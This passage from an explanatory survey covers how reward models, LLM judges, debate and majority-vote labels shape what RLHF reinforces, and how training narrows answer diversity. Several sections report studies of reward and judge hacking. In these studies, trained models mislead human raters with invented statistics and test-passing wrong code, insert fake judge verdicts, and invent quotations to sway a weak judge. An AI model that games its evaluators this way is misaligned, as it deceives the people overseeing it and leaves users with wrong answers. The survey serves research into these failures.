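Here I is mutual information and w sets the strength of the correction. In practice, the first term becomes the usual Bradley–Terry loss. For the second term, a small classifier predicts which answer has the cue (for example, which is longer) from the reward model's internal state, and training penalises the reward model when the classifier succeeds. Unlike methods that only remove correlation, this one can detect a preference that rises with length up to a point and then falls. But every training pair needs a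 label for the cue, so the developer still has to name the bias in advance.

The correction reduced the correlation between length and score from 0.533 to 0.468, the lowest of the methods tested, but most of the correlation remained. Policies trained with the corrected model wrote shorter answers, at 679 tokens versus 754 for the baseline. One of these policies averaged 66.2% on nine benchmarks, up from 62.8%. With a simple length penalty, that policy's average fell to 61.4%, but a policy built on another model improved slightly under the same penalty.

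The method reduced the planted preference for bold text and lists to 51.2% and 52.0%. It raised three of the four RewardBench scores but lowered the fourth from 98.3% to 93.0%. Deleting the planted pairs also removed the preference, but it lowered all four scores by 3.7 to 7.6 points. That is a surprisingly large drop from removing about 2% of the data, and some of it may be variation between training runs.

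Correcting for sycophancy and length together made each correction weaker. The researchers had planted a sycophancy bias by adding "Yes, you are right." to some answers, more often to the chosen ones. In a test that added the phrase to rejected answers, accuracy was 82.6% with no correction, 88.6% with a correction for sycophancy alone, and 84.4% with corrections for both. Real sycophancy rarely comes in a fixed phrase, so it would be harder to label.

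*One Bias After Another* (2026) reports mixed results from a different way of removing agreement, which deletes the direction in a reward model's internal state that separates agreement from disagreement. The researchers measured how often a reward model that had favoured the right answer switched when the user suggested a wrong one. The correction reduced this rate from 36.5% to 16.0% for one model on one set of questions, but increased it from 75.6% to 88.7% for another model on multiple-choice maths problems.

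### Cues that nobody has named

These corrections all require someone to suspect the cue first. *RewardExplainer* (2026) searches for cues instead. The researchers generated explanations for a reward model's scores on 50 pairs of answers, then tested each explanation by changing the answers and checking whether the scores changed as predicted. They found six patterns that a policy might exploit, including repetitive elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and numerical statements of uncertainty. When they trained three reward models against such patterns, all three improved on two bias benchmarks and mostly kept their general accuracy.

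The search can show that a feature raises the score, but someone still has to decide whether it should. For example, a statement such as "I'm 70% sure" may add nothing useful or be the most useful part of the answer. If the number is accurate, correcting the reward model to ignore it would make the reward worse.

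## Which reasoning is reinforced in training

Once a reward model or judge has scored the policy's answers, training makes some kinds of answer more likely and others less likely. In a common method, the policy writes several reasoning traces for the same prompt, and each trace gets an advantage:

advantage = reward for the trace − average reward for all traces on that prompt

Training makes traces with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose the policy writes four traces on the gem problem, two ending in the correct 595 and two in 560. If only the correct traces receive a reward of 1, the average reward is ½, so the correct traces have an advantage of +½ and the wrong ones −½. But if one wrong trace is convincing enough to receive a reward of 1 as well, the average rises to ¾. That trace and the two correct ones then each have an advantage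 of +¼, so training reinforces all three equally.

The advantage normally applies to the whole trace. If a trace reaches 595 after a pointless detour, training reinforces the detour too.

Which reasoning becomes more common therefore depends on the source of the reward, which can be human approval, a judge's verdict after a debate, or agreement among several agents. Each source can fail in a different way. For example, judge hacking occurs when a policy wins approval by exploiting a judge's errors instead of by being right.

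### Human approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training for human approval makes a model more correct or only more convincing. The study used two tasks with answer keys. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a Python program to solve a difficult problem, and the program counted as correct only if it passed every test, 34 on average.

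The training reward imitated human approval. For the reading task, the researchers trained one policy with a reward model based on people's judgments of similar arguments, and another with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model. In a pilot, people had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the key. This reward correlated at 0.59 with people's verdicts, nearly as high as the 0.63 between two people's verdicts.

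People then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after training |
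|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only the questions the model got wrong both before and after training. In the first row, people did worse than chance at choosing between the two answers.

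Training barely changed how often the outputs were correct, which makes it possible to estimate where the extra approval went. Approval counts the right and wrong outputs that people accept, while the error rate counts the wrong ones they accept and the right ones they reject. If the share of correct outputs stays the same, then

rise in wrong outputs accepted ≈ ½ × (rise in approval + rise in error rate)

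Accepted wrong outputs are measured here as a share of all outputs. For programming, the formula gives about 14 points, so almost all the extra approval went to wrong programs. In the first reading experiment, the share for wrong answers rose by about 11 points, while the share for right answers fell by about 5.

Training changed how the models presented wrong answers. Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which people easily noticed. Afterwards, it argued more consistently and backed its answers with more convincing fabricated evidence, selective quotations and subtly wrong claims about cause and effect. One reader accepted a wrong answer about open-access publishing because of its invented statistics.

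After training, the model's programs were harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so people relied more on running tests. Wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, even though the model had never seen those tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full test set but every test the evaluator wrote. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but programs like it often failed the evaluator's first test.

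Carelessness doesn't explain the results, because readers used the full three minutes in both conditions and people spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds compared with 540). Most individuals made more mistakes after the model was trained, including 90% of those judging programs. When Wen and colleagues used the answer key as the reward instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

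The Chatbot Arena result is the most relevant to ordinary RLHF because its preferences came from everyday chatbot use. The programming result is less surprising, since a reward for passing two easy tests encourages programs that pass easy tests. In all three cases, though, what the policy learned from an imperfect imitation of human judgments also misled real people, because human approval would not have risen if the tricks had worked only on the reward model.

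These experiments used small, seven-billion-parameter models and strict time limits. The researchers did not test whether people with more time would have caught the errors. People also judged each output separately as right or wrong, so it is an inference that the same outputs would win side-by-side comparisons.

### A judge who also reads a critique

An opponent might have pointed out that the open-access statistics were invented. Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe Google DeepMind's test of whether such an opponent improves training. The test used competition-style maths problems and an LLM judge, with no human labels. The researchers used the answer key to supply the reward in one comparison, and otherwise only to measure accuracy.

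The solver and the critic were the same model, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, with different prompts. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged during training and could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems on its own. The shared model started slightly below that level but soon overtook it, after which the judge was weaker than the model it supervised.

For each solution, the judge gave eight separate verdicts. If six accepted the solution, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. In the comparison without a critic, the judge read only the solution.

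| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the answer key, which is only about two percentage points. It made a larger difference after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the solver's accuracy fell while the judge's rewards kept rising, but with one, accuracy levelled off near its peak. Developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they would have no good way to know when to stop training.

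The judge's verdicts also stayed reliable for much longer with a critic. Without one, their Matthews correlation coefficient declined steadily. This measure of reliability is 1 when every verdict is right and 0 when verdicts have no relation to correctness.

Besides adding a critic, debate training used a quarter of the learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. Slower learning could have delayed some of the hacking. In preliminary runs, however, critics that did not train alongside the solver worked no better than having no critic, which suggests that the critic's training matters.

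### What the solver learned without a critic

Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions did this 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The solver also wrote in a more authoritative tone, relied on mathematical shortcuts and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

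A person would probably not be fooled by a solution that includes a fake verdict presented as their own. Authoritative wording and skipped steps are more likely to fool people too. In Park and colleagues' experiment, people reported fewer errors in confidently worded traces and often overlooked missing steps, but the traces were about moral dilemmas rather than maths.

With a critic, the solver no longer showed most of these behaviours, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. The judge also went through the solution and the critique step by step.

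Even a perfect judge in this set-up could reinforce bad reasoning, because the verdict concerned only the final answer. A solution that reached the right number through two errors that cancelled out would get full reward. The judge's job is also harder, because even after the critic finds a faulty step, the judge still has to work out whether the final answer is right. That may mean solving the whole problem, when much of the appeal of debate was that the judge would need to check only one disputed step.

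The researchers also tried two ways of reducing hacking without a critic. In one, the judge compared two solutions side by side, as human raters often do. The solver hacked this reward faster than one based on verdicts on single solutions, because the judge chose between solutions for reasons other than correctness. In the other, the solver had to write numbered steps within length limits. Its accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly. Both results come from an LLM judge, but they are a reason to test whether side-by-side labels and tidy layouts make judgments more accurate, rather than assume it.

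### What the critic learned

The critic received a higher reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, even a correct one. Early in training, it often accepted solutions as correct, but later it rarely did, even when its prompt instructed it to confirm correct solutions. Some of its objections identified genuine gaps, while others were quibbles about the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex.

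Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the critic also used bold type and capitals, and demanded that the judge reject solutions for a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". In preliminary runs with no limit on critique length, the critic won almost every debate by making long objections, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. The researchers therefore limited the visible critique to 50, 100 or 150 words, but did not limit the critic's private reasoning. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated, but the solver's accuracy remained stable.

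A dishonest critic can still be useful because developers keep only the solver's first answer once training is over. What the solver learns depends on the difference between the rewards for right and wrong solutions. Suppose, for illustration, that without a critic the judge accepts 90% of right solutions and 70% of wrong ones, a gap of 20 points. If a critic that objects to everything lowers these figures to 70% and 30%, the judge rejects more right solutions, but the gap doubles and the solver has a stronger reason to be right. If the critic later becomes so good at exploiting the judge that the judge accepts only 5% of both, the gap disappears and the solver learns nothing about correctness.

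The 150-word limit may be too short to explain a subtle error. Brown-Cohen and Kenton think judge hacking is probably the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the debaters. If the same is true of human judges, a critic trained on human verdicts might also learn to use length and emphasis. This is plausible because persuasive wording shifted people's verdicts in the detective-story debates, although nobody trained those debaters on the verdicts.

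The experiment also included a weaker judge, which could not reason privately and had to answer in fewer than 50 words. Against this judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. When the solver could reply, accuracy rose close to what the standard judge achieved with a single critique, even though the solver's replies also used capitals and accused the critic. With the standard judge, the reply made no difference. A reply may therefore be most useful when the judge can't check the critic's claims, although Elasky and colleagues found no measurable benefit from further rounds with their weak judges.

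The researchers used the answer key to reward a critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, whether that meant defending the solution or attacking it, but progress was slow. The same model quickly became accurate when it only had to classify solutions as right or wrong, so the difficulty lay in persuading the judge, who may have been stubborn or inconsistent.

Wells and colleagues (2026) got a less encouraging result with a similar design. According to Brown-Cohen and Kenton, Wells and colleagues' solver also became more accurate, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections. The DeepMind researchers point out that Wells and colleagues used easier problems, which the starting model could mostly solve already, and limited the model's private reasoning to 768 tokens. These differences might explain the results, but the models and training methods also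 differed. In both experiments, the solver improved while its critic learned to mislead.

### Debaters trained to win

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained debaters to argue for assigned answers, right or wrong, whereas the DeepMind solver could choose its own answer. As in the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the judge saw only the passages that the debaters quoted from the short story they were debating. Each debate had two rounds of simultaneous speeches.

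The reward came from an LLM judge, GPT-4-Turbo, which the researchers had first fine-tuned on human verdicts from two earlier experiments. Their setup is therefore somewhat closer to training on human labels than DeepMind's is. The fine-tuning also corrected the judge's tendency to agree. Before fine-tuning, the judge sided with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time.

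To create a preference label, the researchers had the debater, a version of Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, write two speeches for the same side at the same point in a debate. They then continued the debate from each speech and labeled as preferred the speech that left the judge more confident in that side. Each of two rounds of training added 7,512 such pairs.

Both speeches in a pair defended the same answer, so the model could learn from the labels only how to argue for a given answer, not which answer was right. Whether this helps the judge depends on whether the winning strategies are more useful to the truthful side than to the other side.

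In this experiment, training the debater apparently reinforced arguments that helped the judge find the right answer. The debater's estimated win rate against the average of all tested versions rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge became about four percentage points more accurate. Training a consultant, which faced no opponent, also made it more persuasive. The judge accepted the consultant's assigned answer 36% of the time before training and about half the time afterwards, but became no better at finding the right answer.

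After training, the debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words. The consultant quoted 70% less, although that change was barely significant, and 98% of the material quoted in its second speech repeated its first. The debater's methods also worked on another judge. Across versions of the debater, win rates with the fine-tuned judge and with an ordinary GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultant. The lower correlation suggests that some of what the consultant learned exploited the particular judge it had trained with.

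Most of the benefit came from letting the judge compare the evidence for both answers, and rebuttals seem to have contributed little. The judge was right 68% of the time after reading one consultant. Averaging its verdicts on two consultants who argued for opposite answers raised accuracy to 72%. Accuracy rose to 75% when the judge read both consultants' speeches together, although neither consultant had seen the other's case. Full debates reached 77%, and debates with one speech per side did just as well as those with two.

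This may also explain why winning and truth coincided here. A debater with the correct answer could usually find better quotations in the story. The weak judge in DeepMind's experiment believed invented quotations, and having the correct answer helps less when a debater can invent evidence. Arnesen and colleagues tested only reading comprehension, and a judge fine-tuned on human verdicts may miss things a person would notice. Their result suggests that training debaters on human verdicts could work when the judge can trust the quotations, but doesn't show that it would.

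### Agreement among agents

Cooperative debate can supply a reward without a judge. Samanta and colleagues trained a small model to prefer the majority answers from its own three-agent debates. When they checked 2,226 answers to 742 problems against an answer key, majority answers were right 68.0% of the time and minority answers 28.1%.

These figures give an estimate of how often the labels were wrong. The two traces in a pair always end in different answers, so at most one can be right. Whenever the minority answer is correct, the label prefers a wrong trace to a right one. If the reported rates applied to pairs, the outcomes would be:

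| Correct answer in the pair | Share of pairs | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 68% | Rewards the right trace |
| Minority | 28% | Rewards a wrong trace over the right one |
| Neither | 4% | Rewards one wrong trace over another |

The true shares could be somewhat different because the rates count individual answers. A problem on which all three agents gave different answers contributes two minority answers, while one with a two-to-one split contributes one. The majority figure may also include unanimous answers, which are probably right more often but produce no pairs. Still, more than a quarter of these labels are probably backwards.

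In one debate, a driver has covered 100 miles on four gallons and has a 12-gallon tank. One agent correctly calculated a range of 300 miles. The other two said 48, and one of them defended that figure in the second round by insisting it had converted the units properly. Because the majority answered 48, the correct trace would have become the rejected one.

Discussion can create a majority for a wrong answer. In another problem, a couple had an 8 pm flight, had to check in two hours early and needed an hour to get to the airport. The agents were asked when the couple should leave home, and first answered 7 pm, 9 pm and 5 pm, so no answer had a majority. After reading the others' reasoning, the agent that had said 7 pm switched to 9 pm, an hour after the flight leaves. The agent with the correct answer, 5 pm, explained the mistake but was outvoted.

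Training still helped because the majority was right far more often than the minority. Reversed labels only add noise if their errors are unrelated, but copies of one model probably share some misconceptions, which would bias the labels.

The researchers report that majority labels worked about as well as labels from an answer key. After training with direct preference optimization, Llama-8B's debates reached 60.8% accuracy on hard maths problems with majority labels and 61.8% with the answer key. On grade-school problems, majority labels did slightly better, at 83.0% compared with 81.6%. In some other comparisons, though, training with the answer key gave very poor results. One method reduced Llama-3B's accuracy on the hard problems from 37.8% to 15.8% with correct labels but raised it to 51.8% with majority labels. Correct labels shouldn't make a model that much worse, so the drop probably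 reflects a problem with the training method, and such comparisons don't show that majority votes are as accurate as an answer key.

Majority labels also reward brevity and correct formatting, which have little to do with being right. The agents had to finish within 256 tokens and put their answers in a set format, and an answer the program couldn't read didn't count towards a majority. Training therefore favoured short, complete traces. When the researchers removed the limit, the trained models still wrote 22–36% less than before training. On a set of common-sense questions, one model's accuracy rose by 59.6 percentage points, but 38.2 of those came from putting answers in the required format. On the maths problems, the researchers attribute nearly all the improvement to better reasoning.

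The training worked mainly by making minority traces less likely, and these would have included correct ones. After debating, three copies of the smallest model all agreed on 43.4% of grade-school problems, up from 13.4% before training. Accuracy also rose, but agreement is a less useful check on an answer when a model has been trained to agree.

None of these labels came from people. Human raters who see the agents' votes might produce similar labels if they side with the majority, but the bandwagon experiments described earlier tested only LLM judges.

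### Steps that several agents share

Agreement can also determine which reasoning steps go into the training data. In *Debate, Train, Evolve*, Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025) had several agents debate until they agreed or reached a limit on rounds, then stored the final answer with a shortened explanation. The explanation kept any step that appeared in at least two agents' reasoning or introduced a new symbolic manipulation.

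In the gem problem, this rule would keep the step that gives 140 rubies, because both agents used it. But if two agents subtracted 35 a second time, the rule would keep that step too. It can remove a mistake made by one agent, but not one that several agents make or copy from one another.

Of the early debates between three copies of the smallest model, 28% included a round in which agents copied a wrong answer from another agent without adding any new reasoning. Agents also tended to prefer the longer of two conflicting explanations, even when its logic was weak. This preference for length can therefore enter the labels before any rater or judge reads the debate.

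Changing the prompt reduced the copying. Each agent had to state why its own answer might be wrong and name a flaw in two other agents' reasoning. It could change its answer only if it added at least one new step.

The rule for keeping shared steps may have less influence on training than it appears to. The published reward is

reward = 2 × (matches the agreed answer) + 0.5 × (correct format) + 0.5 × e^(−length/120)

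Length is in tokens, and the first two brackets are 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The formula doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning steps. Any trace that ends in the agreed answer earns more than 2 points, and any other trace earns less than 1. When the agents agree on a wrong answer, every trace that reaches it therefore earns more than a trace that reaches the correct answer. The length term has a smaller effect, adding 0.30 points for a trace of 60 tokens and 0.07 for one of 240.

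Even so, models usually improved. Srivastava and colleagues report an average gain of 8.9 points across six models on a harder set of grade-school maths problems. The smallest model's accuracy on that set rose from 42.0% to 55.9%, slightly above the 53.3% that three debating agents achieved. If the agents were right about as often on the training problems, nearly half of the agreed answers that earned rewards were wrong. But another model fell from 90.7% to 88.3% on an easier set. The researchers read its training traces and found too many shortcuts that hurt its accuracy.

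### What an answer key changes

With an answer key, a mistake that all the agents share no longer earns a reward. If two agents say 48 miles and one gives the correct answer, 300, the trace ending in 300 becomes the preferred one. The policy also no longer gains by impersonating the judge or inventing evidence, because the reward doesn't depend on persuading anyone.

But an answer key checks only the final answer, so training with one would also reinforce errors like those experts found in physics traces with correct answers.

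When a policy is trained with an answer key, its training rewards can also overstate how much it has learned. In the DeepMind experiment, Brown-Cohen and Kenton found that the gap between rewards on training problems and on held-out problems was much larger with the key than with the LLM judge, though they don't know why. The policy trained with the key was still the most accurate on new problems.

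## How diverse correct answers are lost

A policy can become more accurate during training and still stop producing some correct answers. Training usually rewards an answer for being right or for winning a comparison, so a policy that solves a problem the same way every time can score as well as one that solves it three different ways. Researchers call a severe loss of this variety mode collapse, because the outputs concentrate on the mode, the most probable answer.

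### Wording, answers and methods

The gem problem has one correct total, 595, but several ways to reach it. A solver can count each kind of gem and add 175, 140 and 280, use the fact that rubies and emeralds together come to three times 140, or call the number of diamonds d and simplify the total to 4d − 105. Each method can be written up in many ways. Wording, final answers and methods can therefore vary independently, so each needs its own measure.

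- **Wording.** Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, count the different words that appear in a fixed number of answers to the same prompt.
- **Final answers.** Coverage is the share of the known correct answers that turn up in a set number of attempts. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, measured it on 40 questions with many right answers, such as "Name a US state". It reveals little about a problem with a single right answer.
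- **Methods.** If a model uses its methods with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance that two of its solutions share a method is p₁² + p₂² + … Dividing 1 by this chance gives the effective number of methods, which is 3 for three methods used equally often.

The last measure requires someone to decide whether two solutions use the same method. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) automated a version of this decision for computer programs in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. They removed comments and variable names, turned each program into a tree of its operations, and counted the edits needed to turn one tree into another. This count is only a proxy for difference in method, since two programs can implement the same algorithm but have differently shaped trees.

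### Agents converge before anyone rates them

In cooperative debate, some variety can disappear before a rater sees the answers. Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025) observe in *Multiagent Finetuning* that the final answers are accurate but often similar in style and method. This is to be expected when agents revise their work after reading one another's.

In the gem debate, Agent 1 started with algebra, made a mistake and adopted Agent 2's count. The algebra would have worked if either agent had corrected the mistake. A rater comparing the two final messages would see the same method twice, so their preference label couldn't reward algebra or any other method dropped during the debate. This point about raters is an inference, because Subramaniam and colleagues took their training labels from the agents' majority vote, not from people.

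### Raters favour the familiar

When raters do see an unusual answer, they may like it less than an equally correct one that sounds familiar. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias and trace it to findings in psychology such as the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like things they have encountered before.

To test for it, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. They measured an answer's familiarity as its average log probability per token under a base model, one trained only to predict text, and tested whether familiarity predicted which answer people had rated more helpful.

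More typical answers tended to be rated more helpful. The weight on typicality was 0.57 under one base model and 0.65 under another, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer that was one standard deviation more typical than its rival had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of being rated more helpful, so it would be rated more helpful about 59% of the time.

Two answers with equal correctness ratings can still differ in quality, however. A clumsy or disorganised answer can be correct, and a base model will usually assign it a lower probability than a clear one. Some of the apparent preference for familiar answers may therefore be a reasonable preference for good writing. Differences in length could also account for part of the result, because the test on matched pairs used familiarity as its only predictor.

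Zhang and colleagues also checked four other preference datasets against five base models. In human comparisons of summaries, the base model gave the preferred summary a higher probability in 52% to 56% of pairs, depending on the model. In HelpSteer2, a later set of human ratings, the range was 56% to 61%. The range was similar in UltraFeedback, whose labels came from GPT-4, so switching from human raters to an LLM judge may not remove the bias. These checks are weaker evidence than the first test because the answers were not matched on correctness.

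### What a reward for familiarity does

Suppose that a reward model has learned this preference. The score then has a part for quality, q, and a part for the log of the answer's probability under the starting model, π₀, with weight b:

r = q + b · log π₀

The KL penalty leads training towards a policy proportional to π₀ · exp(r/λ). Putting the score into that expression gives

π₀ · exp(b · log π₀ / λ) · exp(q/λ) = π₀^(1 + b/λ) · exp(q/λ)

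The factor containing q is the same for all equally good answers, so it cancels out. This leaves each answer's starting probability raised to the power 1 + b/λ, an exponent that is greater than 1 whenever raters favour familiar text. Raising the probabilities to this power and rescaling them to add up to 1 shifts probability from rare answers to common ones.

For example, suppose a model solves a problem by three equally correct methods, which it uses 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and it always writes up a given method the same way.

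| Power | Method A | Method B | Method C | Effective number of methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 60% | 30% | 10% | 2.2 |
| 2 | 78.3% | 19.6% | 2.2% | 1.5 |
| 3 | 88.5% | 11.1% | 0.4% | 1.3 |

A power of 3 is only an illustration. The weights measured on HelpSteer can't be used directly in the formula, because they apply to the average log probability per token and the formula needs the log probability of the whole answer. The odds are easier to use. If a reward model learned them exactly, an answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival would score about 0.35 higher. Persuasive wording added the same amount in the detective-story illustration, and training would magnify this gap just as much.

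### Raters who want different things

Variety can also disappear even when no rater is mistaken or biased towards the familiar. Some raters prefer to see the gem problem solved by counting and others by algebra. A standard reward model gives each answer a single score for everyone, so it has to combine these preferences.

Suppose that 60% of raters prefer method A and 40% prefer method B. Everyone in each group may feel strongly, but the pooled labels look the same as if every rater slightly preferred A. The two methods' scores then differ by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the policy starts out using both methods equally often and λ is 0.1, after training it uses A about 98% of the time and B about 2%.

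In a blog post on reward models, ElFadeel (2024) describes a case in which pooling labels does more harm. Wealthy raters of a college admissions chatbot slightly prefer not to hear about financial aid, while low-income raters badly need the information. Since the labels don't record how much the choice mattered to each rater, a reward model trained mostly on wealthy raters learns to give lower scores to answers that mention financial aid. The example comes from a 2024 paper by Poddar and colleagues, and it illustrates the problem but doesn't measure it.

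Skobelev and colleagues, citing work by Siththaranjan and colleagues, note that a reward model fitted to pooled labels in effect ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that gives an answer a point for each rival a voter ranks below it. Collecting more labels from the same mix of raters doesn't recover the minority's view.

### Narrowing without a preference

The previous examples all start with a gap in the scores, which training then enlarges. Training can also reduce variety when the scores are tied. Lanchantin and colleagues point out that a policy rewarded only for a high score does equally well by spreading its answers over all the top-scoring options or by repeating one. In theory, a KL penalty keeps tied answers in their original proportions, but this may not happen in real training.

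An experiment with invented people suggests that preference training can reduce the variety of correct answers even when the labels don't favour one over another. Researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a first name, a city of birth and an occupation in a set data format, and the training labels depended only on whether the format was valid. Before training, about 4,550 of 10,000 outputs were valid, with roughly 1,390 different first names among them. After direct preference optimization on pairs drawn from the model's own latest outputs, nearly all 10,000 were valid, but they contained only about 1,160 different first names. The number of different cities fell from about 630 to 320.

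The published figures fall from 30.5% to 11.6%, which makes the loss of names look larger than it was, because they divide the number of names by the number of valid outputs, and valid outputs more than doubled. Even so, the trained model produced fewer names despite having more valid outputs. The researchers blame a feedback loop in this kind of training, in which the new pairs the policy learns from become more alike as its answers do.

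Much of the narrowing can happen earlier, in supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to follow instructions by imitating example answers. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems written by successive versions of one open model, Tulu-3-70B, on a scale where 100% means that the poems have nothing in common. Each stage of training roughly halved the score, from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference training. The first drop came before preference training, so typicality bias in preference labels can't explain it.

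Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, found the same order of events in smaller models from two open families, Tulu 3 and OLMo 2. They set 15 tasks, such as picking a random digit, and worded each one in 100 ways. The base models' choices depended heavily on the wording. After supervised fine-tuning, the models made nearly the same choices whatever the wording, and the pattern matched one the base model had already produced for some prompt. Preference training then mostly concentrated the choices further on the already popular options. Tasks like picking a random digit are very different from reasoning, but they make it easy to see which stage of training reduces variety.

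### Where training keeps or widens variety

The September 2026 study by Skobelev and colleagues shows that supervised fine-tuning doesn't have to make a model's answers less varied. They divided the similarity among a model's answers by the similarity among people's answers to the same questions, so a ratio above 1 means that the model's answers vary less than people's.

On a large set of programming problems, four small models started with ratios of model to human variety between 0.74 and 1.64. The two Gemma models varied less than human programmers, and the two Qwen models varied more. Fine-tuning on human-written programs moved all four closer to 1, increasing variety in the Gemma models and reducing it in the Qwen models. On three opinion surveys, three of the four models started with ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and every model came within 10% of the human level after training on more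 than about 3,000 human answers. Small datasets were less reliable. The model that started closest to human variety on the surveys became narrower at first, then recovered with more data.

Differences in training data probably explain why these results seem to contradict the collapse in Tulu and OLMo. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned on many people's answers to each question, so the training data contained varied answers to imitate. Ordinary instruction data often pair a prompt with a single model answer.

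The programming result has another weakness as evidence about correct methods, because the human programs had all passed their tests, whereas the model's programs only had to be readable as Python. Some of the variety in either direction could have been variety in mistakes. The experiments also used no preference labels, so they don't contradict the finding that preference training reduces variety. That finding doesn't hold for every task. Skobelev and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kirk and colleagues in which RLHF made summaries less varied but didn't meaningfully change variety in instruction following.

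Subramaniam and colleagues kept reasoning varied by training each agent separately. Three copies of a model answered a question and debated it, and the majority answer served as the label. Each copy then trained only on its own first-round solutions that matched the majority, while three more copies trained as critics on their own revisions. Because no copy trained on another's outputs, their reasoning could diverge.

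Between the first and fifth rounds of this training, accuracy on competition maths rose from 58.8% to 66.0% for one model and from 22.5% to 28.2% for another. When the researchers instead trained a single model on the pooled solutions, accuracy stopped improving after one round and then fell. The separately trained agents' solutions stayed as varied as before on one measure and became more varied on another, while the single model's solutions became more alike.

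Both measures compare the text of the solutions, so the agents may have differed more in wording than in method. The approach also takes a lot of computing power, since a developer has to train and run several models instead of one. The experiments used four high-end graphics processors, and answering the test questions took 12 to 24 hours.

### When less variety is harmless

Losing diversity is an improvement when the lost answers were wrong. If a policy used to answer the gem problem with 595, 560 or 225 and now always gives the correct answer, 595, its answers are less varied but better. This probably accounts for part of the growing agreement in models trained on majority votes, since their accuracy rose too. A fair test of diversity loss would therefore measure variety only among correct answers.

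Losing a correct method may not matter much either if the remaining one works equally well and the user only wants the total, but it matters when the usual method fails. Suppose only method C from the earlier table can solve a hard problem. If C has its original share of 10%, the chance that ten attempts include it at least once is about 65%. If its share is 0.4%, the chance is about 4%. A developer who tests the policy on one attempt per problem, using problems that method A can solve, would see no change.

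Majority votes also become less reliable when traces share a method, because they are likely to share its mistakes. In creative writing and simulated surveys, variety is part of what the user asked for, so repeating one good answer many times is a failure.

### Rewarding good answers that are rare

Lanchantin and colleagues' remedy, Diverse Preference Optimization, changes which outputs go into the training pairs. The policy generates many answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them. The method chooses the most unusual answer among those scoring near the top and rejects the most ordinary among those scoring near the bottom, whereas standard practice pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. The developer sets how wide these two groups are and how to measure unusualness, for instance by low probability under the model. The rest of the training works as in direct preference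 optimization.

For the invented people, the average share of different names, cities and occupations was 54.1%, compared with 8.5% under the standard method. The abstract reports this gap of 45.6 percentage points as "45.6% more diverse", which understates a sixfold difference. In another task, the model listed five words for a story with a given title. When the groups covered the top and bottom 30% of the score range, the lists were 74.6% more varied than under the standard method, but the quality score was 6.4% lower. For the title "The Eyes of the World", 16 lists contained 58 different words instead of 31, with no loss in average score.

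Widening the groups brings in more unusual answers but lowers the quality further. A fixed rule or a reward model scored all the answers, so the results don't show whether people would notice the drop. The tasks were also creative, and in creative tasks an unusual answer is rarely wrong. In maths, a rare answer with a high score could be an overlooked method or an error that the reward model scored too highly, and this way of choosing pairs would promote both. If the reward model has typicality bias, some good but unusual answers will also score too low to enter the top group.

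Song lists related methods that intervene elsewhere. For example, CRPO adds rewards for novelty and surprise to the reward for usefulness, and Spectrum Tuning trains the model on many valid answers.

### Separate reward models for groups of raters

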